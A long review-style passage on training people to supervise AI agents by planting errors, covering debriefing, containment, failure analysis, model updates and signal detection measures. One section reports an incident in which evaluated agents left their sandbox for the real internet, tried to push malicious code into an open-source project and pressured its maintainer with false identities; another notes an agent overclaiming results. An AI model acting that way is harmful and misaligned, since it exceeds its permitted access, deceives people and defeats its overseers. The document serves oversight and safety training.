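Where the evidence is always on the screen, as in an X-ray, eye-tracking can help explain why someone missed it. *A review of eye tracking for understanding and improving diagnostic interpretation* describes how Kundel and Nodine used it to classify radiologists' mistakes in looking for lung nodules. Kundel and Nodine called a miss a search error if the radiologist never looked at the nodule. If the radiologist looked at it for less than 600 milliseconds, they counted the miss as a failure to recognise the nodule. If the look was longer, they assumed the radiologist had recognised the nodule but made the wrong decision about it. Search errors made up about 30% of the total, recognition errors 25% and decision errors 45%.

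The cut-off is questionable. *From "satisfaction of search" to "subsequent search misses"* points out that some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others, so a single threshold may put errors in the wrong class. *Changes in Visual Attention Patterns for Detection Tasks* uses one second instead, and adds a category for lesions that the observer rated as not visible. Trainers could usefully adopt that category, because if a smudge hides the pack size in the catalogue, the exercise is at fault and the buyer should not lose a mark.

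General eye movements are less informative than looks at a particular spot. In the programming study, the average rate of fixations was lower in tasks where people fixed the defect. But among participants who fixed one defect and missed another, the rate was higher in the task where they succeeded. Han and colleagues counted how often people's eyes moved between the AI's advice and the X-ray. Some participants could open a card showing which part of the image to check, and when the advice was wrong, these participants looked back and forth more often. The comparison depended on knowing which six pieces of advice were wrong. For most office work, though, putting the evidence behind a click is much cheaper than giving every trainee eye-tracking glasses.

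### What to do with the record in the debriefing

The trainer can now discuss with each buyer what went wrong. A buyer who never looked needs to learn where to find the pack size and which orders call for checking it. One who opened the catalogue but missed the number could practise writing down the expected pack size before opening the page, which makes a mismatch easier to notice. A buyer who deferred to the agent already knew enough, so the trainer can ask why the agent's reply was convincing. Perhaps it sounded certain, or the buyer was not sure they had the authority to reject an order.

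Even simple feedback may have helped participants in the programming study. They did three tasks, saw the results of their work, and then did three more. They fixed 10 of 36 silent defects in the first round and 18 of 35 in the second. Nearly all did some extra checking in both rounds, but the share who recognised the defect rose from 31% to 54%, so they seem to have checked better rather than more often. However, every participant received the feedback, so ordinary practice might account for the improvement. One participant also recalled suspecting "a trap in the questions" after failing a task, which is different from learning what to test.

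The debriefing should also cover the order of events. When a silent defect came immediately after a task the agent had visibly failed, participants fixed 12 of 24. When a correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat it as suggestive. Still, if a buyer catches the defect in the filter order right after an obvious blunder in the eighth order, the trainer should be slow to conclude that the buyer would have caught it without a recent visible failure.

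### When trainees blame the system

Trainees sometimes insist that they did nothing wrong and that the software is at fault. Chen and Ma (2026), in *Empowering 9-1-1 Calltaking Training with Generative AI*, counted such complaints in a training system for emergency call-takers in Nashville. A language model plays the caller over an ordinary telephone line, and software checks the trainee's handling of the call against 1,651 protocol requirements, such as asking for the address within the first few exchanges. The researchers planted no failures and used the AI to play callers and assess trainees, so the study bears on how to settle disputes, not on whether people learn to catch AI errors.

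Over six months and 1,120 sessions, 28.24% of the reported system "errors" were cases of the system correctly enforcing the protocol after a trainee's mistake. One trainee believed that asking for a caller's address counted as verifying it, and complained of getting no credit for verification. On the recording, the trainee asked for the address, heard "123 Main Street" and moved on without confirming the spelling, asking about cross-streets or checking the map.

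When a trainee reported an error, the system brought up the linked timestamped recording, activity log and reason for the assessment. Quality-assurance staff compared these with the agency's standards to check whether the trainee was right before the report reached the developers. If the developers had acted on the complaint alone, they might have removed a check that call-takers need.

The figure also means that for nearly three-quarters of the reports, the evidence did not show a trainee's mistake, so trainers should not assume that a complaint is an excuse. In a test on 1,244 real calls, the system's assessments agreed with experts' about 95% of the time, so some of its assessments may be wrong.

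Chen and Ma attribute the mistaken complaints to stress, partly because they were more common in complex scenarios and occurred at every level of experience. But complex calls also involve more rules to misunderstand, and experienced people can share a misunderstanding. The address case looks more like confusion about a word than a reaction to pressure. The distinction matters in a debriefing because a trainee who misunderstood the rule needs a clearer rule.

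A buyer who missed the filter order could similarly complain that the price list gave the unit as a single item. The trainer should acknowledge that this is true. The record shows that the trainer changed the list, and the log shows whether the buyer opened the catalogue that contradicted it.

How the trainer presents feedback may affect whether people stay for the next session. The Nashville system originally listed everything a trainee had missed. After Chen and Ma's team added the steps the trainee had done well, completion of the most complex scenarios rose from 76% to 89%. Other changes may have contributed to the rise, and completing a session doesn't show that the trainee learned from it, but the addition takes almost no effort.

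### Errors that nobody planted

A real agent may also make mistakes of its own during an exercise. Suppose the eleventh order is meant to be correct, but the agent sends it to a supplier that the company stopped using last year. The buyer notices and rejects it. If the trainer relies on the list of planted errors, they will count this correct rejection as a false alarm.

The trainer should record the unexpected error separately, mark it as unplanned, and save the agent's inputs, output and model version. Someone other than the buyer or the trainer should then establish the correct output. The buyer should get credit for catching the error. If the buyer missed it, the trainer should show it to them in the debriefing but leave the miss out of the score, because nobody checked beforehand that the buyer could get the evidence needed to catch it.

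Some of these errors will be consequences of planted ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calls this a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. For example, after spending €12,000 on filters, the agent might run out of budget for the month and postpone an urgent order for fans. To check whether the planted error caused the delay, the trainer can rerun the session several times with the correct price list. If the fans then arrive on time in every run, the planted error probably caused the delay, and the trainer can treat both as one failure with two chances to notice it. If the delay persists, the agent has a problem that the trainer didn't plant, and whoever runs the live version needs to know about it.

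### Keeping the failure inside the exercise

Containment works best in layers, so that a mistake in one of them doesn't let an order for 400 boxes reach a real warehouse.

Synthetic data is the easiest layer of containment to provide. The trainer invents the supplier, the staff and the past orders, so an order accidentally sent outside the exercise is addressed to a supplier that doesn't exist and reveals nothing confidential. The Nashville trainees likewise spoke to simulated callers, and the training system had no access to live emergency calls. But invented data does not stop an agent with internet access from finding a real supplier.

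To contain failures, the exercise needs an isolated network with no route to the company's live systems or the outside world. The trainer has to test the isolation from inside the exercise, since Anthropic found that a misconfiguration had connected supposedly offline security tests to the open internet. If the agent needs to consult a supplier's website, the trainer can put a stored copy on the isolated network.

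Disabling actions protects against gaps in the network's isolation. The ordering tool only returns a realistic confirmation number, and the email tool delivers every message to the trainer. The agent should also have no passwords that work on live systems. Telling the agent not to place real orders is not a substitute for these measures, because ignoring that instruction could be one of the mistakes the exercise produces.

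The instructor must also be able to stop the exercise. This requires a switch that cuts off the agent's tools whether or not the agent cooperates. To know when to use it, the instructor needs a live view of everything the agent does, including actions that don't appear on the buyer's screen.

Finally, the trainer has to remove the planted error. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* distinguishes two ways a fault can outlast an attempt to undo it. The system may keep false information and reuse it later, or restoring the system may fail to reverse effects outside it. In the purchasing example, correcting the price list would not be enough if the agent had already saved a note that filters come singly. Deleting the whole training copy and starting the next session from a clean one is safer than undoing changes one at a time. Rana and Ivanov's purchasing tasks each start with a fresh database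 in this way.

A buyer who leaves before the debriefing may also go back to work believing the planted claim that the supplier now sells filters singly, and place a wrong order even when no AI is involved. The trainer should therefore tell every trainee about every planted error before they return to live work, even if there is no time to discuss their performance.

The fault record should remain after the clean-up, but it contains information about individual employees' performance. In Nashville, the researchers replaced identifying details with codes and kept audio recordings only until quality-assurance staff had used them to validate the results.

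### The July 2026 incident

An evaluation of AI models' hacking ability at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) shows what can happen when one of these layers is missing, although it did not involve operator training. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents were supposed to break into a simulated network, but in 10 of 122 runs they took unauthorised actions on the real internet. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of actual harm.

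AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. They didn't need to break out of the virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, and none did. AISI had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier models and, by its own account, did not reconsider quickly enough as models became more capable.

Monitoring and cleanup were also weak. AISI had no monitoring designed to watch the test as it ran, and its general security monitoring did not raise the alarm until 28 July, three days after the behaviour began. Staff then stopped all the runs within an hour. One agent had left accounts and other material on GitHub, a platform where programmers share code, and later agents found and used them. AISI had to work with GitHub to remove what was left, because resetting its own machines could not delete it.

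AISI is now adding finer network controls and live monitoring, and it will require a justification for any internet access. A purchasing exercise is much less dangerous than a hacking test, but its designers could easily allow open internet access for the same reason, to make the agent behave more like the one the buyer will supervise. The risk can seem acceptable until a new model does something the old one never tried.

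### How test drivers practise on faults

The people who supervise prototype self-driving cars have had to solve these problems with a vehicle that can kill someone. These test drivers sit in the car while the system drives and take over when something goes wrong. The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC, 2019), whose members included Ford, General Motors and Toyota, published voluntary guidance on training them.

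Drivers start in a classroom and then drive the car themselves on a closed course. They must pass a written exam and a driving assessment before they work with the automated system. They then return to the classroom to learn about the system's sensors and their weaknesses, so that they can adjust their trust as conditions change. Back on the closed course, they first go through scripted scenarios in which the trainers know what the system will do.

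Fault-injection training begins only after that. The trainers put the system into situations it can't handle, so the driver has to intervene. They also have it drive in a degraded state so that drivers learn to recognise the signs. They can use a simulator for faults that might injure someone, but AVSC cautions that a simulator can't reproduce the feel of driving and does not replace practice in a real car.

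After another written test and an assessment on the closed course, drivers move to public roads, where experienced staff supervise them. Some start as passengers or co-drivers. AVSC rules out fault injection on public roads. Drivers later return to controlled settings for refresher training, which includes injected faults because drivers seldom need their fault-handling skills on the road.

Containment thus loosens only once faults are no longer planted. On a public road, all the failures come from the system itself, and an experienced colleague is there to help. A company could train buyers in the same order: lessons first, then planted errors in an isolated copy of the purchasing system, then real orders that an experienced buyer countersigns.

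AVSC's guidance is less thorough about tracing. It recommends that crews log anomalies and unplanned interventions after each trip and that a separate team review unfamiliar events, which is a good model for handling errors that nobody planted. But it does not specify which faults to inject, how many each driver should face or how quickly the driver should respond.

SAE, the engineering standards body to which the consortium belongs, incorporated most of this guidance when it revised *Safety-Relevant Guidance for On-Road Testing* (J3018, 2020). The revision also raised the document's status from an information report to a recommended practice. SAE advises pairing novices with experienced testers. The December 2020 edition is still current.

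J3018 does not cover people who supervise a vehicle remotely, because SAE thought too little was known about such testing to give even preliminary guidance. This limits what other fields can borrow from it, since most people who oversee AI agents also work at a screen, away from whatever the agent affects. J3018 also does not cover the collection and retention of data on drivers' performance.

The blog post *SAE J3018 for operational safety* (2024) recommends J3018 as a minimum for companies that test on public roads, but criticises it for paying little attention to whether safety drivers reduce the risk. J3018 seems to assume that trained drivers will be effective, and the post urges companies to monitor whether they are. Companies could start with records from the closed course, because trainers know when each injected fault began and can measure how long the driver took to notice it and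 take control.

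## Which failures are worth teaching, and how are they found?

AVSC advises companies to inject faults but leaves the choice of faults to them. Engineers have a long-established way to choose faults for machines whose parts they know, but trainers have to choose them for language models by working backwards from mistakes a model has already made.

### Listing what can go wrong

Failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) comes from industries such as aerospace, car-making and medical devices. Engineers list how each part of a system could fail, what would cause the failure and what it would lead to. In the AutoCAMS space capsule, for example, a valve can leak, block or stick open.

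*Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn, 2025) applies a similar analysis to the points where a person and an AI exchange information. Its example is a hypothetical AI that recommends landing sequences to air traffic controllers. The example draws on a real incident from December 2023, in which a controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after it had declared a fuel emergency.

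The analysis has five steps. The analysts draw a diagram of what the controller and the AI each do, and mark every point where one passes information to the other. At each point, they go through a list of general failures, such as unstable output, and turn each into a specific one, such as a recommended sequence that keeps changing. Finally, they use the diagram to trace each failure's possible causes and consequences.

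One specific failure is a recommendation that the controller can't understand. This might happen because the data is at the edge of the conditions the AI was designed for, or because the AI's recommendations change with every small change in the input. The controller might then stop reading the recommendations, or accept them without understanding them. Larwood and colleagues suggest warning controllers when the AI nears the limits of its design, training them to calibrate their trust, and monitoring them for unusual patterns of acceptance. A trainer could also turn the failure into an exercise by showing controllers a baffling recommendation and seeing who ignores it, who accepts it and who works out their own sequence.

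A full analysis identifies more failures than anyone can practise handling, so the trainer has to rank them. *Monitoring Agentic Systems Before They're Reliable* (2026), which adapts FMEA to AI agents, multiplies each failure's severity by its probability and by exposure to it. By that measure, a wrong insulin dose once a month could outrank a daily spelling mistake.

### Why a language model needs a record of errors

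An engineer can work out how a valve might fail from the way it is built, but a language model's design gives little indication of where it will go wrong, because the model has no separate part for converting units or reading contracts. One question Larwood and colleagues ask about the machine is whether there is "persistent structure to unacceptable responses produced by the system." Answering that for a language model requires collecting many of its answers, marking them right or wrong, and seeing what the wrong ones have in common.

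Intuition is a poor guide to where AI systems fail. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, point out that people who have seen a language model write poems assume it can do simple arithmetic, which earlier models often got wrong.

*Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) sorts 1,049 errors that three OpenAI models made as meeting assistants. The most common type was a confident paraphrase of something ambiguous (27.3%), followed by unjustified numbers or claims of completeness (16.9%) and remarks credited to the wrong speaker (16.0%). In another 13.4%, the model made a decision sound more final than it was. Someone listing possible failures in advance, instead of working from a record of errors, could easily overlook this last type, which could cause problems if a team acted on a decision nobody had made.

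These categories describe the mistakes themselves, so they are useful for teaching operators what to look for, but less useful for teaching them when to check. An operator can't see that a summary overstates a decision without checking it. To teach operators when to check, the trainer needs patterns in what the AI receives, such as meetings in which people postponed a decision, because operators can recognise these before knowing whether the summary is right.

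### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for deciding whether a pattern of this kind is worth teaching:

coverage = wrong answers within the pattern / all the model's wrong answers

error ratio = wrong answers within the pattern / right answers within the pattern

Suppose a company's AI assistant answers 1,000 questions from staff and gets 100 wrong. The trainer notices that 60 of the questions require converting units, and that the assistant got half of those wrong. The trainer also notices that 500 questions "involve several details", and that the assistant got 80 of those wrong.

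| Pattern | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio | Answers to check per error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Converting units | 30 | 30 | 0.30 | 1.0 | 2 |
| Several details | 80 | 420 | 0.80 | 0.19 | 6.25 |
| All questions | 100 | 900 | 1.00 | 0.11 | 10 |

The trainer should teach the narrow pattern, converting units. An operator who checks those 60 answers can find 30 errors, or one for every two checks. The vague pattern covers many more errors, mainly because it includes half of all the questions. Finding an error there takes more than six checks, only modestly better than the ten needed when choosing answers at random. The vague pattern is also hard to apply, because operators could easily disagree about which questions involve several details.

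The narrow pattern still leaves 70 errors among the other 940 answers, an error rate of 7.4%. An operator who trusted everything except unit conversions would miss all 70 errors.

The error ratio needed depends on the stakes. In their tests, Stringham and colleagues use a minimum of 0.5, which means that at least one answer in three is wrong. They add that 0.33, or one in four, may warrant attention in medical diagnosis. When the stakes are lost time, a check that reliably finds errors is worthwhile if the error rate multiplied by the time lost to a missed error exceeds the time the check takes. If a check takes two minutes and a missed error wastes five, only the unit conversions are worth checking. If a missed error wastes an hour, every answer is worth checking, and the pattern only shows where to be most careful.

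Both measures count all errors equally, so a misspelt name counts as much as an order ten times too large. A trainer could correct for this by finding patterns in the error record and then ranking them by severity, as in FMEA. The error ratio is also undefined when the model gets everything in a pattern wrong, because the formula divides by zero. Stringham and colleagues left one such type of maths problem out of their analysis, although a pattern like that is the easiest to justify teaching. The plain error rate avoids this problem.

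### Patterns that arise by chance

A trainer who examines enough possible patterns will find some that look bad by chance. To guard against this, Repantis, Gawde and Singh (2026), in *Measurement Under Selection*, compare each pattern's error rate with the rate for all other questions, then shuffle the labels at random to see how large a difference can arise by chance. A pattern that stands out must also hold up on a separate set of questions.

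They tried the procedure on Claude Haiku 4.5. In one test, the model had to find codes in linked tables, and it answered 102 of 160 questions correctly. It was wrong 65% of the time when it had to follow a chain of three lookups from a project to its code, compared with 7.5% when one lookup was enough. The procedure confirmed this pattern, but it confirmed none of the 48 candidate patterns in samples from two public benchmarks.

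The benchmarks may still have contained patterns. The samples had only 150 and 115 questions, and in simulations of that size the procedure confirmed a true difference of 15 percentage points less than one time in ten. A trainer who wants to find moderately strong patterns therefore needs a much larger record, which is expensive if an expert has to mark every answer.

### Can people learn where an AI fails?

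Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag (2021), in *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars*, tested this with something close to a controlled failure environment. They first analysed a real question-answering model but found only a few small groups of questions on which it did badly, so they simulated an AI instead. They sorted questions into 11 topics, such as music and soccer, and made the AI always right on some topics and always wrong on the others.

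Participants read a passage and either answered a question about it or pressed a button to let the AI answer, without seeing its answer. Fifty of them trained on nine examples. After each one, they saw the correct answer, the AI's answer and two contrasting examples, and wrote down a rule. MIT News' *When should someone trust an AI assistant's predictions?* gives "This AI is not good at predicting flowers" as an example of such a rule. The fifty then answered 15 new questions without feedback, with their own rules on the screen.

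Only 25 of the 50 trained participants wrote accurate rules. They averaged 62.8 on the test, and the other 25 averaged 53.5, on a scale of 0 to 100 that measures how closely an answer's wording matches the correct one. This gap may exaggerate the value of the rules, because careful readers would probably write better rules and also answer more questions correctly. The trained group as a whole averaged 58.2, almost the same as an untrained group's 57.6, but the untrained group had the advantage of seeing the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

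Even the people with accurate rules often failed to follow them, and MIT News reports that the researchers could not explain why. Half of the trainees missed the pattern in an AI that got whole topics wrong every time, which is also discouraging because a real model's errors are rarely so regular.

In a later study, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) gave people the rules instead of asking them to work the rules out. The researchers first recorded how people did a task alone and when they chose to rely on the AI. A program then grouped similar examples and searched for groups in which people would do better if they relied on the AI more, or less. A language model described each group and revised its description when the program found examples that didn't fit. For instance, one description of night-time highways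 didn't mention that the roads were empty. When the program found a picture of a busy city street that matched the description too well, the language model added that the highway was uncongested.

Unlike coverage and error ratio, this method accounts for what people already do. If every operator already catches a certain kind of error, teaching it helps little, however often it occurs.

In one task, participants looked for traffic lights in blurred photos of roads, with 50 people in each group. Those given only a general description of the AI were right 77.2% of the time when using it, while those also given lessons describing its strengths and weaknesses were right 82.6% of the time. A third group practised with feedback on examples chosen by another method, without those descriptions of strengths and weaknesses, and was right 80.4% of the time. This was not significantly better than having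 no lessons, but it was too close to 82.6% to show that the descriptions made the difference, so some of the benefit may have come from practice with feedback.

In the other task, people answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a benchmark of academic and professional subjects, with help from GPT-3.5. The lessons had no effect on their scores, which were 75.0% without the lessons and 74.4% with them.

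Mozannar and colleagues suggest two reasons. The model's explanations often already signalled uncertainty, and people working alone were much less accurate than the model, scoring 52.8% against its 72.9%. If the model gets 45% of hard maths questions right and a participant would get 35%, the participant will do worse by overruling it, even knowing that it is weak at maths. The participant could therefore judge the AI well and still gain nothing, unlike an operator who can consult a reference book or a colleague.

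### Why the lessons had no effect

Stringham and colleagues investigated whether the result was due to a lack of patterns, poor descriptions of them, or the way Mozannar and colleagues measured success.

The errors did follow some patterns. GPT-3.5 had an error ratio above 0.5 in every MMLU mathematics subject and in two of the health subjects, which together accounted for 36.7% of its health errors. Stringham and colleagues also examined 4,900 school maths problems, whose creators had labelled each one by the skill it required. GPT-3.5 passed the 0.5 threshold on five skills, which covered 37.6% of its errors. The stronger GPT-4o passed it on only one, which covered 11.2% of its errors. If that trend continues, the errors of better models will be harder to summarise in a few lessons.

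They then tested whether four automatic methods could recover these known patterns across seven combinations of model and subject matter. Another language model rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect match).

| Method | How it works | Lowest score | Highest score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | Shows a language model all the wrong answers and asks what they have in common | 2.86 | 4.47 | 3.58 |
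| D5 | Asks a language model how the wrong answers differ from the right ones | 2.40 | 3.43 | 2.98 |
| IntegrAI | Mozannar and colleagues' method from 2023 | 2.40 | 3.13 | 2.89 |
| Mapper graphs | Maps similar questions and merges neighbouring groups with many errors | 1.67 | 4.53 | 3.25 (six combinations) |

Stringham and colleagues read the descriptions themselves and found that a score of 4 generally meant enough detail to teach from, while a score of 3 often meant that something important was missing. No method reached an average of 4. For errors in abstract algebra, the direct method mentioned field extensions and cyclic groups, which a mathematician would recognise, while IntegrAI referred to complex problem-solving and logical reasoning, which could describe many other questions in the benchmark.

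The scores measure whether a method found the known patterns, but not how many false ones it also produced. The direct method in particular uses none of the model's right answers, so it can't show whether the model usually succeeds on the same kind of question. A trainer could use it to suggest patterns, then count the right and wrong answers that fit each one.

To test the last explanation, Stringham and colleagues repeated the MMLU study with a different measure. They asked 20 people whether they would use the AI for each of 20 questions, taught them about its strengths and weaknesses, and then asked again about the same questions. Participants did not have to answer the questions, so their own knowledge mattered less. After the teaching, 18 of the 20 were better at predicting when the model would fail. The average improvement was large compared with the differences between people (Cohen's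 d = 0.88).

The lessons, including the descriptions that Stringham and colleagues consider poor, came from the 2023 study. People learned something from them, so poor descriptions can't be the only reason the lessons had no effect in that study. The choice of measure probably mattered too.

The average improvement conceals large differences between subjects.

| Subject | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
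|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

None of the lessons mentioned moral scenarios, but one said the model was good at questions related to sociology, and Stringham and colleagues think participants applied this to moral questions too. Participants predicted failure on 16 of the moral questions before the teaching and on only three afterwards. In statistics and machine learning, they may have applied a warning about mathematics too widely. Operators who apply a reassurance too widely let errors through, whereas doing the same with a warning wastes time on unnecessary checks.

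The overall result calls for caution for several reasons. The study had no untaught group, and everyone saw the same questions twice, so some people may have improved just by thinking about them again. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried recruiting online, but trusted only two of six pilot participants to have understood the task. GPT-3.5 was also an old model by 2025.

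Most of the improvement may also have come from understanding the test better, rather than the AI. Five of the questions fitted none of the lessons, and the correct answer to them was apparently "uncertain". Accuracy on these questions rose from zero to 63%, perhaps because the teaching made clear when to choose that option. If they counted towards the overall score, they alone would have raised it by about 16 percentage points. The average overall gain was 20 points for people without graduate training in computer science and 11 for the rest.

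The task also differs from an operator's job. Participants decided whether to consult the AI before seeing its answer, whereas an operator already has the answer and must decide whether it is wrong. The study therefore offers some evidence that people can learn a model's weak subjects, but no evidence that they catch more of its mistakes.

### When the model changes

Lessons about a model's weaknesses can go out of date as soon as its supplier replaces it, even with a better one. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of small, downloadable language models. Across five updates, the new version got wrong between 25% and 29% of the questions that the old version had got right on a hard multiple-choice benchmark, although overall accuracy rose in four of the five cases. On simpler school maths problems,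 the figure ranged from 2.6% to 23.6%.

Some of the lost answers were probably lucky guesses by the old version. Cacioli (2026) dealt with this in *Beyond the Mean* by asking each version every question ten times. From Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3, average accuracy rose by 2.8 percentage points, and most questions showed no reliable change. But excluding questions the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong, Qwen 3 was reliably better on 47% of the rest and reliably worse on 39%. It got worse at law, and Llama got worse at physics after an update. An operator who had learned that the old Qwen was dependable on legal questions would have been less prepared for the new one.

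The kinds of mistake can also change between models. In *Evaluation-as-Search*, decisions that sounded too final made up 17.5% of GPT-4.1's errors but only 8.5% of the newer GPT-5.2-chat's. Invented or over-specific action items rose from 8.3% to 15.8%. These are shares of each model's errors, so they do not show which model erred more often. But they suggest that a course built around GPT-4.1's mistakes would give too little time to invented action items once a company switched to GPT-5.2-chat.

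*What Prompts Don't Say* (2025) reports that one minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write answers that people could skim, and 14% less likely to mention customer support. Updates were more likely to damage features that users had never explicitly asked for. Operators may have come to expect those features without realising that nothing guaranteed them.

Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, uses the term "update opacity" for users' inability to understand how or why an update has changed a system. He cites experiments in which the joint accuracy of people and AI fell sharply after an update and recovered as people adjusted. He also notes that two hospitals may update their copies of the same system separately. A doctor who moves between them could then rely on a lesson from one copy that doesn't hold for the other.

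Suppliers could reduce the problem. *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) proposes penalising new errors when retraining a model, so that it improves without failing where users have learned to trust it. The supplier may have to give up some accuracy for this compatibility, and most trainers can't make that choice for a commercial model.

Some weaknesses recur across models. *FailureScope* (Saban, 2026) grouped 2,664 tasks by which of 18 models failed them. Results from some models predicted another model's failures with a score of 0.88, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Part of this may reflect that some tasks are hard for every model, but the result gives trainers a reason to prefer failure patterns that several models share.

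### Teaching patterns or teaching checks

A trainer can teach buyers that the purchasing agent confuses boxes with single items, or teach them to compare every quantity with the supplier's catalogue. Knowing the pattern saves time because buyers can focus on the orders most likely to be wrong. Comparing every quantity takes longer, but it would still work if an update made the agent start confusing boxes with pallets.

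Checks have limits too. Comparing quantities would not reveal that a new version had begun using last year's prices, and the Berlin experiments suggest that practising one check does little to help people catch errors that require a different one. The check therefore needs to be fairly general, such as comparing every figure in an order with its original source. Knowing the pattern of a failure adds little when the failure is very common. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5 overclaimed in 77 of 100 research tasks. Someone who supervises such an agent should compare its conclusions with its evidence every time.

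None of these studies compares the two kinds of lesson directly. The evidence on updates favours making checks the core of a course and adding a few patterns to show where the checks matter most. The patterns should mainly be warnings, because an outdated reassurance could lead an operator to skip a check that has become necessary, whereas an outdated warning wastes time.

The trainer also needs to retest the patterns after every update. In the example of the 1,000 questions, the trainer would ask the new version the same questions and count the errors again. If it gets only six of the 60 unit conversions wrong, that 10% error rate is no higher than the old version's overall rate, and the trainer can probably drop the warning. But one run is not enough. Cacioli found that asking each question once missed 42% of the questions on which a model had reliably changed, and wrongly flagged 25% of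 those on which it had not.

The old questions may also miss weaknesses that the new version has acquired. *ProbeLLM* (2026) describes a program that searches for new failures automatically, but warns that an ambiguous question or a wrong answer key can look like a model failure. Someone should therefore check what such a program finds before a trainer builds a lesson on it.

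## Does the training make operators better judges or only more suspicious?

A buyer who rejects every purchase order will catch every planted error. If the trainer counts only caught errors, this buyer gets a perfect score, even though rejecting the correct orders would leave the company without supplies it needs. To find out whether a course has improved trainees' judgment, the trainer must also count how often they reject correct orders.

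### Measuring discernment and suspicion separately

The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the operator rejects, and the false-alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the operator rejects. Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study decisions under uncertainty, combines the two rates into two measures:

sensitivity d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

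The function z gives the point below which a given percentage of the area under the bell curve lies, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(5%) is about −1.64.

The theory assumes that every output gives the operator some impression that it might be wrong. Right outputs mostly give a weak impression and wrong ones a stronger one, but both vary, so their two bell curves overlap. The distance between the centres of the curves is d′. It is zero for anyone who rejects right and wrong outputs equally often. The criterion c is the point at which the operator starts rejecting, measured from halfway between the centres. An operator with a high c demands a lot of evidence of error, and c falls as the operator becomes more suspicious. (Doctors use "sensitivity" for the hit rate alone, as in the mammogram studies.)

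Suppose an operator reviews 1,000 outputs, of which 50 are wrong, before a course and another 1,000 like them afterwards.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs rejected | 20 of 50 (40%) | 35 of 50 (70%) |
| Wrong outputs accepted | 30 | 15 |
| Right outputs rejected | about 48 of 950 (5%) | 190 of 950 (20%) |
| Sensitivity d′ | 1.39 | 1.37 |
| Criterion c | 0.95 | 0.16 |
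| Correct decisions overall | 92.3% | 79.5% |

The course has halved the number of errors the operator accepts, but d′ has barely changed. The operator is no better at telling wrong outputs from correct ones and now rejects more of both. At the original d′, lowering the criterion enough to catch 70% of errors would mean rejecting about 19% of correct outputs, which is almost exactly what happened here. If the operator had learned to catch 70% of errors while still rejecting only 5% of correct outputs, d′ would have risen to 2.17.

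Overall accuracy is a poor substitute for the two measures. It falls in this example, which hints at the problem, but an operator who accepted everything would be right 95% of the time. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), a user study of labels on AI-generated images, separates the measures because accuracy mixes people's ability to tell true claims from false ones with their general tendency to answer one way.

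Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, apply the same theory to a test of how well job candidates work with AI. In one type of task, software inserts errors into an AI's draft and the candidate has to correct them. To pass, candidates must catch the errors and leave correct content alone, because a test that scores only the errors caught "rewards suspicion". So far, the evidence for the grading rules comes from simulated candidates.

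### When more suspicion is worth having

In the example, the course prevented 15 accepted errors but caused about 143 extra needless rejections, or 9.5 for each error prevented. The change is worthwhile if an accepted error does more than 9.5 times as much harm as a needless rejection. If someone needs five minutes to sort out a needless rejection, an accepted error has to be worse than losing about 48 minutes. Preventing a wrong insulin dose easily justifies the extra rejections, as long as a short delay doesn't harm the patient, but preventing a clumsy sentence in a meeting summary does not.

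The ideal criterion depends on the base rate of errors and on how harmful accepting an error is compared with rejecting a correct output. Under Peh and colleagues' formula, the operator's old criterion would be ideal if accepting an error were about five times as harmful, and the new one if it were about 15 times as harmful.

Practice on failures might be worth paying for even if it only makes operators more suspicious. Telling operators to reject more would be much cheaper than a simulator, but warnings about AI errors have had mixed results.

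When an operator rejects many outputs needlessly, the colleagues who deal with the rejections may also stop taking them seriously. After the course, 190 of the operator's 225 rejections (84%) are needless. *Adaptive Cognitive Mechanisms to Maintain Calibrated Trust and Reliance in Automation* (Lebiere, Blaha and colleagues, 2021) cites research on anaesthesia in which health workers thought many of the alarms were false and ignored them. People who do this may also ignore a genuine alarm.

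### What people do after seeing a machine err

Operators who become too suspicious may stop using a system that performs better than they do. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports this tendency in experiments with statistical models.

In the first experiment, 361 people played admissions officers and predicted how well past MBA students had done from details such as test scores and interview ratings. A statistical model predicted the same thing much more accurately (its predictions had a correlation of 0.53 with the real results, against 0.16 for the participants' predictions). One group first saw 15 of the model's predictions alongside the real results, a second made 15 predictions of their own and saw how they had done, a third did both, and a fourth did neither. Everyone then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to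 $10.

People who had seen the model's results were less likely to choose it. Three further experiments with 1,800 people confirmed this, including two in which the participants' errors were almost twice as large as the model's. Most people who saw both sets of predictions had seen the model do better. In three of the four experiments, even those who had were significantly less likely to choose it than people who had never seen its results.

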